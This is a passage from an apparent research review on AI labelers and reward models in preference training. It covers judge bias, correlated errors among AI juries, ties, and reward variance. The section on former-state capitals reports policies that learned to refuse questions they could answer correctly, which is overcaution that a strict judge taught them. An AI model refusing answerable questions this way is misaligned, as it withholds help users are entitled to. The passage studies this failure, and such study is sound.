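Other evidence on own-family preference is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even when authorship was hidden. The effect was about as large when the researchers included other models from the same family. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no measurable preference in a test with answers from three models.

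A labeler's preference for answers from its own model family matters most in datasets that mix answers from several models, because the reward model could learn to favor that family too. When both answers come from the policy, neither has this advantage, though the labeler might still prefer the one it finds more predictable.

### Twelve verdicts about capitals

The most detailed evidence about which mistakes spread comes from rewards given directly by AI judges. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) completed 814 training runs with two policies, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each policy answered short factual questions from memory or replied "I don't know". It earned 1 point if the grader accepted its answer, 0 if the grader rejected it, and 0.5 for "I don't know".

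The judge estimated the probability that an answer was correct, and the researchers set the threshold for accepting it. At a threshold of 0.5, one judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained policies' answers, including many wrong ones, and the policies learned to answer almost everything. To teach them to abstain, Yue and Vance made the judge stricter. At the strictest setting, it accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers and rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, although it gave that answer a 96% chance of being right.

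The Llama policy correctly answered 12 of the 750 training questions by naming the capital of a former state, and the strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the policy refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had answered correctly before, none of which had appeared in training. It still named nearly all the capitals of present-day countries that it had answered correctly before. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so training had not erased that information.

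To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of its verdicts from a more lenient setting, where it accepted as many answers as an answer key would. They then changed only the 12 verdicts about former states. The policy refused 5% of questions about former states' capitals when all 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. The policies abstained on only 8% and 6% of ordinary test questions, so the overall abstention rate did not reveal the difference.

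In many cases, the policy turned a tendency in the judge into a near-absolute rule. One strict judge rejected 84% of the Llama policy's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The policy trained with it refused 89% of the questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones. The scoring helps explain this, because "I don't know" earns half a point, so answering a kind of question scores higher on average only if the judge accepts more than half of the answers. However, the policy sometimes refused even when answering would have scored higher. When a different strict list rejected only 4 of the 12 answers, the Llama policy still refused 85% of the questions about former-state capitals.

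Yue and Vance measured each kind of mistake's effect on new questions as a share of its effect on training questions. That share was very small for mistakes about individual answers.

| The grader's mistake | Share of the effect on new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepts an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers | 1% |
| Rejects right answers on a random half of each kind of question | 4% |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges would not | 9% |
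| Accepts wrong answers that all the judges would | 26% |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejects right answers on certain kinds of question | 77% to 87% |

In the top row, the policy memorised wrong answers one question at a time and learned nothing that applied elsewhere. In the bottom two rows, it could recognise the pattern from the answer's length or the question's wording. This supports the premise that patterned errors are more dangerous than random ones, although random rejections also made policies refuse more often when there were enough of them.

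The study was limited to short factual questions and fairly small policies that could abstain on any question, and most comparisons had only two to six runs per condition. Strictness was also part of the cause, since the judges' bias against former states did little or no harm at the default threshold, and a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused no loss of capitals at its own default. The researchers also looked for similar patterns in open-ended requests, but the judges' mistakes there were not concentrated in particular categories, so they could not test the effect.

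The study used the judge's verdicts to train the policy directly, without a reward model. A reward model trained on the same verdicts would first have to learn the pattern from 12 examples, and the study cannot show whether it would. Preference data can teach refusals, though, as it did with Anthropic's early, evasive assistant.

### Juries of judges

One possible remedy is to let several models vote. Yue and Vance tried a majority vote of five judges, which told right answers from wrong ones better than any single judge. At the same strictness, however, the majority still rejected 11 of the 12 former-state answers from the Qwen policy and 10 of the 12 from the Llama policy. After training, the policies refused 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. A vote removes a mistake only if most judges don't make it, and these judges largely shared a weakness.

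Shared mistakes are common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with answers from 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' mistakes was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

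where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation. Nine judges come to 2.2 votes. At this correlation, no number of judges could exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. In a separate test on preference pairs, the kind of judgment an AI labeler makes, the nine judges were worth 2.0 votes.

On the main dataset, the majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be fewer than one. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Giving better judges more weight closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the real and simulated panels.

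A jury of AI judges can still help, because a developer can't tell which judge is best without human labels. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling, found that a panel of 21 judge configurations was worth only about 2.6 independent votes but still beat every member. Judges from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt. A jury can reduce mistakes specific to one judge, but it does little to correct biases that most judges share.

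### Inverting a labeler that is consistently wrong

A labeler that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, provided someone knows to reverse its verdicts. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, train a reward model that learns when to do this. They give each labeler $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$ and set the probability that it prefers A to B to

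$$P_k(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

A positive $\alpha_k$ means the labeler tends to pick the answer with the higher score. A value near zero means its choices are unrelated to the scores, and a negative value means it tends to pick the answer with the lower score. Training fits the reward model and the trust values together, and a negative value makes a reliably wrong labeler useful.

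The method has to work out which labelers are wrong. Reversing every score and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the right reward and its opposite fit the labels equally well. Hosseini and colleagues start with equal trust in every labeler and no score differences, so the majority determines the direction. The method found the right direction in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable labelers and one that tended to prefer the worse option. It never found the right direction when only one labeler was reliable and the other three tended to prefer the worse option.

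When most labelers were reliable, the benefit carried over to policies in simulated control tasks. With one of four labelers giving reversed labels, a robot arm learned to sweep an object into a target about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a policy trained on the true reward. Standard training on the same labels left the success rate near zero.

The method requires a record of which labeler supplied each label, a reliable majority, and labelers that behave consistently. The labeler in the medical example fails the last condition. It is right on 80% of pairs, so the method would give it positive trust and leave its medical mistakes in place. In the simulations, the method gave less weight to labelers that reversed their choices only some of the time, but it did not invert their labels.

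A developer could give each labeler a separate trust value for each kind of question, although Hosseini and colleagues leave context-dependent trust to future work. This would work only if the majority were right about every kind of question, and Yue and Vance's jury shows that most judges can be wrong about the same kind. Inversion also assumes that everyone is trying to judge the same thing. If people have different values, it could reverse a minority's legitimate preferences.

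### Checking agreement by category

The medical labeler's fault would be obvious if the developer calculated agreement separately for medical questions. The developer can also calculate agreement separately by features of the answers, such as length. If the labeler agreed with people 95% of the time when they preferred the longer answer but only 55% of the time when they preferred the shorter one, that would reveal a bias toward longer answers.

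Measuring agreement by category requires enough human labels in each one. The 12 former-state capitals made up 1.6% of Yue and Vance's training questions. A category of that size would have about 48 pairs in a random sample of 3,000 human-labeled pairs, about as many as Google used to choose its prompts. An agreement rate measured on 48 pairs can be off by as much as 14 points by chance. That is precise enough to show that a labeler is nearly always wrong, but not to distinguish 80% agreement from 70%. If a developer checks a hundred categories, a few will probably look bad by chance, and the developer would need more human labels to check whether those categories really are bad.

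The developer must also choose the right categories. When Yue and Vance grouped questions by type, those about capitals had the lowest rejection rate of the ten types they compared for the Llama policy, at 18%. Most of the capital questions were about familiar countries, which hid the problem with former states.

Yue and Vance suggest a check that needs few or no human labels when questions have definite answers. Before training, the developer collects answers that the policy gives almost every time, which are usually correct, and counts how many the judge rejects in each category. With the Llama policy and the strictest judges, this count predicted fairly well which categories the policy would later refuse, with a rank correlation of 0.65. The correlation was only 0.14 at the more lenient setting that matched the answer key, where the policy rarely refused to answer the test questions. For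 open-ended answers, consistency is weak evidence of quality, so a similar check would need human judgments.

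## Which quality differences the labels must get right

A developer can sort labeled pairs by kind of question and by how much better one answer is than the other. A wrong label barely matters if the two answers are almost equally good, and doesn't matter if the policy never writes answers like the ones in the pair. The labels have to be right about the remaining pairs.

### Relevant distinctions

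A quality difference matters if it separates the answers a policy usually gives from better ones it already writes at least occasionally. Training can only reinforce answers that the policy produces, so ranking two answers correctly doesn't make a reward model more useful if the policy would never write either.

A short calculation shows how much each pair matters. Suppose a small training step multiplies the probability of each answer $y$ by $e^{\eta r(y)}$, where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\eta$ is a small number, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If $q$ is true quality, the policy's average quality changes by about $\eta$ times

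$$C = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))\,(q(y) - q(y'))\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over pairs of answers drawn from the policy $\pi$. A correctly ranked pair adds to $C$ and a wrongly ranked pair subtracts from it. A pair counts for more when the policy often produces both answers and when the answers differ greatly in quality.

Imagine a reward model that recognises garbled answers but prefers competent answers to excellent ones:

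| Answer | True quality | Score | Share early in training | Share late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled | 0 | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| Competent | 2 | 3 | 40% | 58% |
| Excellent | 3 | 2 | 10% | 40% |

Early in training, $C$ is 1.46, so the policy improves quickly, and the wrongly ranked pair lowers $C$ by only 0.04. Late in training, the same mistake lowers $C$ by 0.23, and few garbled answers remain to offset it. $C$ falls to −0.11, so further training makes the policy worse, even though the labels and the reward model haven't changed.

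### Large gaps and small ones

Reward models are much better at recognising large differences than small ones. For *Llama 2*, Meta's annotators recorded how much better the preferred answer was. *Llama 2* (2023) reports the accuracy of two reward models, each on its own kind of test pair:

| Preferred answer | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
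| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The policies trained with these reward models improved over several rounds, even though the reward models' overall accuracy was only 63%. The Meta researchers write that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for the policy. This fits the formula for $C$, but they report no experiment that isolates the effect.

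Small gaps may matter little to users too. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates how an answer's accuracy, as scored by a judge, affects which of two responses people choose. When two otherwise similar responses score 10 and 7, a typical user who accepts one of them picks the more accurate one only 57% of the time. Most of the value of accuracy comes from avoiding the bad answers at the bottom of the scale.

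A preference of 57% corresponds to a gap of 0.28 points in the Bradley-Terry model, and detecting it takes about 28 times as many labels as detecting a preference of 80%. Fine distinctions therefore take many more labels to learn, and each one contributes little to the policy.

### Simulated walkers, early and late

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, a 2024 Apple paper by Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, offers the most direct comparison of early and late training. The researchers trained policies to make a simulated two-legged figure stand, walk or run. Each task comes with a formula that scores the figure's movements. They compared labels from people with synthetic labels, which always favored the movement with the higher score. They trained a reward model on each set of labels, then used each reward model to train a policy.

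Fifty people judged each pair of video clips, with the option to vote for a tie or "cannot tell", and the majority vote became the label. Training lasted 500,000 steps and included ten rounds of 100 labeled pairs, with the last round at step 190,000. The researchers scored each policy with the task's formula, then divided that score by the score of a policy trained directly on the formula.

All three tasks used the same clips in the first round, so the results after that round compare labels for identical pairs.

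| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and synthetic labels match, first round | 71% | 75% | 58% |
| After one round: human labels | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| After one round: synthetic labels | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Before the last round: human labels | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Before the last round: synthetic labels | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round: human labels | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
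| After the last round: synthetic labels | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

After one round, the policies trained on human labels performed better on every task. The gap was smallest for running (0.05), where the two sets of labels matched least, and largest for walking (0.18), where they matched most. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that two sets of labels can produce similar policies without matching closely.

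The result for running, however, may reflect too little training. Running is the hardest task, and even the policy trained on the formula may barely have begun to run, in which case no labels could have made much difference. Many mismatches also arose because people called a pair a tie, which the formula never did, rather than because they ranked the pair the opposite way. The researchers suspect that these ties are why the human labels worked better at first.

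Policies trained on human labels performed about as well as those trained on synthetic labels until the last round of labels, then fell behind, most of all on standing. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people became less able to guide the policy as its movements approached the target. If so, human labels would be adequate only for large differences, but other results in the study don't fit this explanation well. Agreement among the people judging the clips rose during training, from a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.1 to 0.45, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human and synthetic labels for standing also matched slightly more often in the later rounds, although standing ended with the widest gap between policies.

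People may instead have wanted something slightly different from what the formula measures. The policy that learned to walk from human labels actually ran, with both feet leaving the ground. Because the formula both supplied the synthetic labels and graded the policies, any such difference in taste would look like a failure of the human labels. The study also covers only three tasks, and a perfectly consistent formula is a poor stand-in for an AI labeler. The study gives good evidence that matching labels and good policies don't always go together, but little evidence about why human labels fell behind.

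Metcalf and colleagues also tried choosing the 100 first-round pairs on which people agreed most.

| Pairs used | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Pairs with the least agreement produced the worst policies, but on two tasks, the pairs with the most agreement did worse than randomly chosen ones, perhaps because the clearest comparisons covered too narrow a range of movements. Agreement may be more useful for measuring how strong a preference is than for filtering pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses agreement this way and reports matching a standard reward model's final result on one benchmark with about 30% fewer pairs.

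### Learning from two weak answers

The answers in a training pair don't have to be as good as the policy's own. Geng, Ivison and colleagues argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) that a policy can learn from the difference between two weak answers and end up writing better answers than either. They started with Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, as it was before preference training. For each prompt, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote one answer and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the other. The researchers always labeled the larger model's answer as better, without reading either.

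The original Tülu 3 preference data used answers from much stronger models, and GPT-4o chose among those answers. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks after direct preference optimization on different sets of preference pairs.

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5 billion over 0.5 billion | 59.3 |
| Llama 3 billion over 1 billion | 61.1 |
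| Qwen 3 billion over 1.5 billion | 63.4 |
| Same Qwen pairs, labeled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

The best weak pairs beat the original data by 0.4 points, effectively a tie. For 19.5% of these pairs, GPT-4o disagreed with the labels based on model size, but relabeling them did not raise the average score. Labels that were right on average about a substantial quality difference worked as well as labels from a careful comparison of each pair.

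Several controls suggest that the direction of the difference caused the improvement. In one, a Llama model averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer before training. After it learned to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it averaged 81.1, and nearly every word was a heading. It averaged 1.1 when the labels were reversed and 6.1 when both answers in each training pair had three headings. In another, a Llama model's score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3 after it learned to prefer its own answers over a smaller model's. With the labels reversed, the score fell to 63.2 instead.

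The heading experiment also shows that correct labels can push the policy past the best answer when the labeled answers are far from the policy's own. The policy learned that more headings were better, but the pairs didn't show when adding more stopped helping.

The size of a quality difference matters as well as its direction. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Policies trained on pairs with a larger average difference in rating performed better, up to a difference of about 0.55 points, after which the results levelled off. Training on pairs that preferred the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32-billion or 14-billion one made the policy worse than it was before training. In both cases, training made the preferred answers less likely as well as the rejected ones, so the policy may have been unlearning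 good behaviour. Learning from small differences between strong answers can therefore harm a policy, at least with direct preference optimization.

### Why the difference can be enough

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their result for a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the angle between its direction and the correct one. Let $\alpha_0$ be the cosine of this angle for the student, which is the model in training, and let $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines for a better and a worse teacher. A cosine of 1 means perfect accuracy. Training moves the student toward the better teacher and away from the worse one, which helps at first if

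$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s$$

Here $s$ measures how much the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's existing errors. Unrelated errors rarely align when there are many dimensions, so $s$ is usually small. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of possible pairs of teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate would improve a student that is 80% accurate.

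The advantage shrinks as the student improves. The factor $1 - \alpha_0^2$ falls 14-fold, from about 0.35 for a student with 80% accuracy to 0.02 for one with 95%. The typical size of the right-hand side falls only about threefold, so the teachers' shared errors become more important. The proof also assumes that those errors are unrelated to the student's, which is doubtful for language models because they often make the same mistakes.

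These experiments trained the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. The basic lesson should also apply to reward models, because direct preference optimization uses the same Bradley-Terry loss to learn which answer is better. But a reward model must then score the policy's own answers, which may differ from both weak answers in a training pair.

That step can fail. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, found that adding 5,000 answers from other models to 5,000 from the policy did not make a standard reward model better at guiding the policy, though they note that much larger datasets of this kind have worked. Consistent with this, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) concludes from reward models trained on four public datasets that ranking new answers well requires both large differences within the training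 pairs and comparisons that connect to the new answers. A developer who uses the weak-pair recipe to train a reward model would need to check how well the model ranks the policy's answers.

### Do mistakes on near-ties do harm?

Many disagreements between a labeler and people concern answers that are hard to tell apart. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied an openly available reward model that was trained partly on Anthropic's human labels but still ranked 26% of 160,800 pairs of answers against the human label. GPT-4 Turbo, which marked whether each answer was helpful and harmless, gave both answers the same marks in 73% of pairs. This probably overestimates ties, because yes-or-no marks cannot show that one helpful answer is more helpful than another.

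Where GPT-4 Turbo did find a difference, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training on these labels, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both times. Some of the reward model's apparent failures may therefore reflect questionable human labels. Revel and colleagues found that the reward model also tended to go against the human label when the two answers were very similar. They did not train a policy, so we can't tell from their study whether these disagreements did any harm.

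*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing this. The team trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data and measured the strength of each preference by the average gap between the two responses' scores. In one near-tie, with an average gap of 0.0027 points, a user wanted help with a running routine, and the two responses were "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?"

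The researchers then sorted the pairs by strength, divided them into tenths, and trained a new reward model on each tenth.

| Pairs, from weakest to strongest | Result of training on them alone |
|---|---|
| Lowest 20%, where the ten models contradicted the label | Worse than guessing |
| Next 20%, near-ties | About 50% accuracy |
| Remaining 60% | Clearly better than guessing |

The reward model learned almost nothing from near-ties and learned the wrong order from reversed labels. Flipping the labels in the lowest group made them useful. This result partly follows from the method, because the researchers defined the lowest group by its conflict with what models had learned from the rest of the data. But GPT-4 gave some independent support. On separate test pairs, it agreed with the original label on 16% of the 500 weakest, 54% of those near zero and 96% of the 500 strongest.

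Near-ties can still do harm if the training data present them as clear wins. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, had a model translate each sentence 32 times and scored the translations automatically. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two closest in score as a near-tie, labeling the slightly higher one the winner. Adding the near-ties to the clear pairs made the trained policy translate worse and kept it closer to its starting point, and the same happened with summaries.

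The near-ties acted as a brake. If people split evenly between two answers, the ideal policy keeps their relative probabilities where they started. Chen and colleagues removed the harm by labeling near-ties as ties and changing the model of preferences. In one version, which dates from 1967, the probability that A wins outright is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\Delta - \log \nu)$$

where $\Delta$ is A's lead in score and $\nu$ sets how common ties are. With $\nu = 3$, two equally good answers tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. A tie label then pulls the scores together instead of forcing one ahead. An AI labeler's soft label of 0.5 has a similar effect in the standard loss.

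Discarding every close pair would waste data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that the two answers' ratings differed by less than one point in about half of the pairs in two common AI-labeled datasets. Direct preference optimization worked worse on close pairs than on pairs with large differences, but the same close pairs improved the policy when it was trained to imitate the preferred answer. Pang and colleagues attribute the harm to training that lowers the probability of both answers. A reward model scores answers instead of generating them, so this harm may not affect it.

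Ties can also protect against bias. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) takes a preferred answer, changes a feature that shouldn't matter while keeping the content roughly the same, and trains the policy to treat the two versions as equal. If an AI labeler favored long answers, pairs of equally good short and long answers could counteract that bias. *SoliReward* (2025) similarly uses tied pairs to stop video reward models from giving a few samples extremely high scores. But real ties are hard to identify. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates the probability that each pair is a tie, but its estimates averaged 10% for pairs that most annotators called ties and 8% for pairs on which they all agreed.

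### When only fine distinctions remain

As a policy improves, it becomes harder to tell which of its answers is better. Over 14 batches of human labels for *Llama 2*, near-ties became much more common and clear preferences rarer, because newer versions of the policy were writing the answers.

Zhang and colleagues show why mistakes about the best answers matter more later. They rank the starting policy's answers by true quality from 0 to 1 and assume that the reward model's scores cover the same range but may put the answers in the wrong order. If $g(u)$ is the true quality of an answer with score $u$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, the win rate against the starting policy is

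$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

The factor $e^{u/\beta}$ gives more weight to high-scoring answers, especially when $\beta$ is small and the policy can move far from its start. We can use the formula to compare two reward models that each correctly rank 75% of pairs of answers from the starting policy. One reverses the order within the worse half of answers, and the other reverses it within the better half.

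| KL divergence | No mistakes | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| 0.31 | 72% | 70% | 62% |
| 1.3 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 3.6 | 99% | 99% | 51% |

A reward model that makes mistakes about bad answers and one that makes mistakes about good answers are almost equally useful at first. Later, the policy stops giving bad answers, so mistakes about them no longer matter, but mistakes about good answers cancel nearly all the improvement.

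The labels need to get right the largest quality differences that remain among the answers the policy still gives. In this calculation, "good answers" includes everything above average, and the harmful reward model makes a large mistake by preferring an average answer to the best one. If it only confused answers of nearly equal quality, the loss would be small. The calculation therefore need not contradict the view in *Llama 2* that clear differences matter most.

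Bias does more harm at this stage because the same bias decides more comparisons when answers are close in quality. A labeler that overrates longer answers by 0.5 points will still prefer a short answer that is 2 points better, but it will also prefer a long answer that is 0.3 points worse. Coarse ratings can also hide small differences by producing ties. *IdeaReward* (2026) found that AI judges limited to whole numbers often gave both research ideas the same rating in more than 40% to 60% of pairs.

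Zhang and colleagues tried to distinguish better among good answers. Their experiments used an AI judge with rubrics and no reward model, so the results are indirect evidence about labels. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then compared strong answers and added criteria that separated them. In one example, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the answer mention urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The table shows the rubrics' accuracy, measured against GPT-4.1's judgments with ties counted as wrong, and the resulting policy's win rate against a stronger model on medical questions.

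| Rubric | Accuracy, weaker answers | Accuracy, stronger answers | Policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 66.2% | 40.3% | 21.7% |
| Refined with four pairs of strong answers | 68.9% | 49.2% | 31.4% |
| Refined with four more varied pairs | 69.8% | 47.9% | 34.4% |

Refinement improved accuracy most on the stronger answers, and the policy improved too. In longer training runs, policies trained with the original rubrics peaked early and then declined, while those trained with the most refined rubrics kept their gains for much longer. But the rubrics that trained the best policy were slightly less accurate on strong answers than those that trained the second-best, so accuracy on strong answers does not fully determine how good the policy is. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the policies, so the improvement may partly reflect its own preferences.

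## Ranking accuracy and how far apart the scores lie

In Google's study, the less accurate of two reward models trained the better policy. One possible reason is that accuracy measures only whether two scores are in the right order. Reinforcement learning also depends on the gap between them, because training raises an answer's probability more the further its score lies above the policy's average. A reward model can therefore rank every pair correctly but score the answers so close together that the policy learns very little.

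### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure these gaps with reward variance. For a question $x$ and a policy $\pi$, it is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers that the policy writes:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x, y) - r(x, y'))^2\big]$$

This average depends mostly on the answers the policy is likely to give, so the same reward model can have high variance with one policy and low variance with another.

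Razin and colleagues prove that low variance makes training slow. Let $t$ be the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount, with very small steps and exact gradients. Then

$$t \;\ge\; \frac{C}{\big(\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{Var}(r)]\big)^{1/3}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over the training questions. $C$ depends on the size of the improvement, the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to its weights. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's own score.

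The proof relies on softmax, the function that language models use to turn internal numbers into probabilities. With a softmax policy, the gradient (the direction and size of each update) shrinks as reward variance falls. Razin and colleagues show that low variance also prevents the gradient from growing quickly after the first few steps, so training stays slow. Their result gives only a minimum training time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast training or any improvement in true quality.

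### Four answers and two reward models

Suppose a policy gives one of four answers to a question. Reward model one ranks all six pairs of answers correctly, while reward model two gets one pair wrong, scoring answer a above answer b.

| Answer | Probability | True value | Model one | Model two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g (garbled) | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 33% | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.3 |
| b | 33% | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.2 |
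| c | 33% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Let the policy be a softmax with one adjustable parameter per answer. If $q$ is an answer's true value, $Q$ is the policy's average true value and $R$ is its average score, then $Q$ first rises at the rate

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = \sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(q(y) - Q\big)\big(r(y) - R\big)$$

This is 0.0009 under model one and 0.0338 under model two, so the policy improves about 36 times faster with model two, the less accurate model. Training directly on the true values gives 0.0356, only slightly more than model two. The factor of 36 depends on the update rule. With the simpler step from the previous section, which multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta r}$, the policy improves about 13 times faster with model two.

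Model one scores a, b and c in the right order but almost identically. Its reward variance is 0.010, compared with 0.128 for model two, and 98% of model one's variance comes from the garbled answer. Training on model one's scores can therefore teach the policy little except to avoid the garbled answer, which it already gives only 1% of the time.

Razin and colleagues prove a more extreme version of this result. For any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow, while another that ranks almost every pair wrongly makes it fast. The second model only has to score one very good answer far above all the others. These models are mathematical constructions, and the proof doesn't imply that accurate reward models usually work poorly for training. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly.

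### Dividing by the spread

Multiplying every score for a question by the same number to spread the scores out has no effect under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the multiplication.

In the example, dividing by the standard deviation over all four answers reduces model two's advantage from 36 times to about 10 times. The garbled answer scores so far below the rest that it accounts for most of model one's standard deviation. But GRPO uses the standard deviation within each sampled group, and with eight answers per group, 92% of groups contain no garbled answer. In those groups, dividing gives model one's scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 1 the same standard deviation as model two's scores.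 The two models then train the policy at about the same speed.

So GRPO can remove the effect if the small gaps are reliable. A perfectly accurate model's gaps are reliable by definition, but a real reward model's scores contain errors. If each of model one's scores had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the model would rank c above b only 64% of the time. Dividing by the spread would enlarge these errors along with the real differences. The same errors would hardly affect model two's ranking of c, which leads by at least 0.7.

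*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that under GRPO, the minimum error in the estimated update is inversely proportional to reward variance. If the variance falls to a quarter, a developer needs four times as many answers per question to keep this minimum the same. On the other hand, *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge and Liang, 2026) proves that dividing by the spread speeds up training under mild conditions, because it adapts the step size to each question. But in the paper's experiments on maths problems, different ways of normalising the rewards gave statistically indistinguishable results for 7-billion-parameter models.

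*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) contains the most relevant experiment. With Bradley-Terry rewards, removing the division by the spread improved both the quality and the variety of the policy's answers. Removing it made little difference when the rewards were sparse and noise-free. This suggests that the division is riskiest with learned reward models, including those trained on AI labels.

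### Accuracy and variance in a trained policy

Razin and colleagues tested their theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. In place of human preferences, they used scores from an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They also used ArmoRM to label the training pairs for five new reward models.

The five models differed in where their training answers came from. On-policy pairs contain answers sampled from the policy, and off-policy pairs contain answers from other sources, here the UltraFeedback dataset. The researchers used on-policy pairs for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the questions. They also built a sixth model with perfect accuracy but low variance by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half of the questions.

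| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect accuracy, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers rescaled each model's scores to have a standard deviation of one across all questions and answers. A variance of 0.630 among answers to the same question is therefore about 63% of the total, and the rest is between questions. Only the variance among answers to the same question helps a policy choose a better answer. For the true reward, it was about a quarter of the total.

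The perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate models did. Early in training, one of the learned models improved the policy more than the true reward did. After the first of six training epochs, the improvement in true quality had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance and −0.507 with off-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.940.

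These correlations are based on at most seven reward models, and they were weaker when the researchers repeated the experiment with a smaller policy:

| Experiment | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | −0.507 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | −0.070 | 0.892 |
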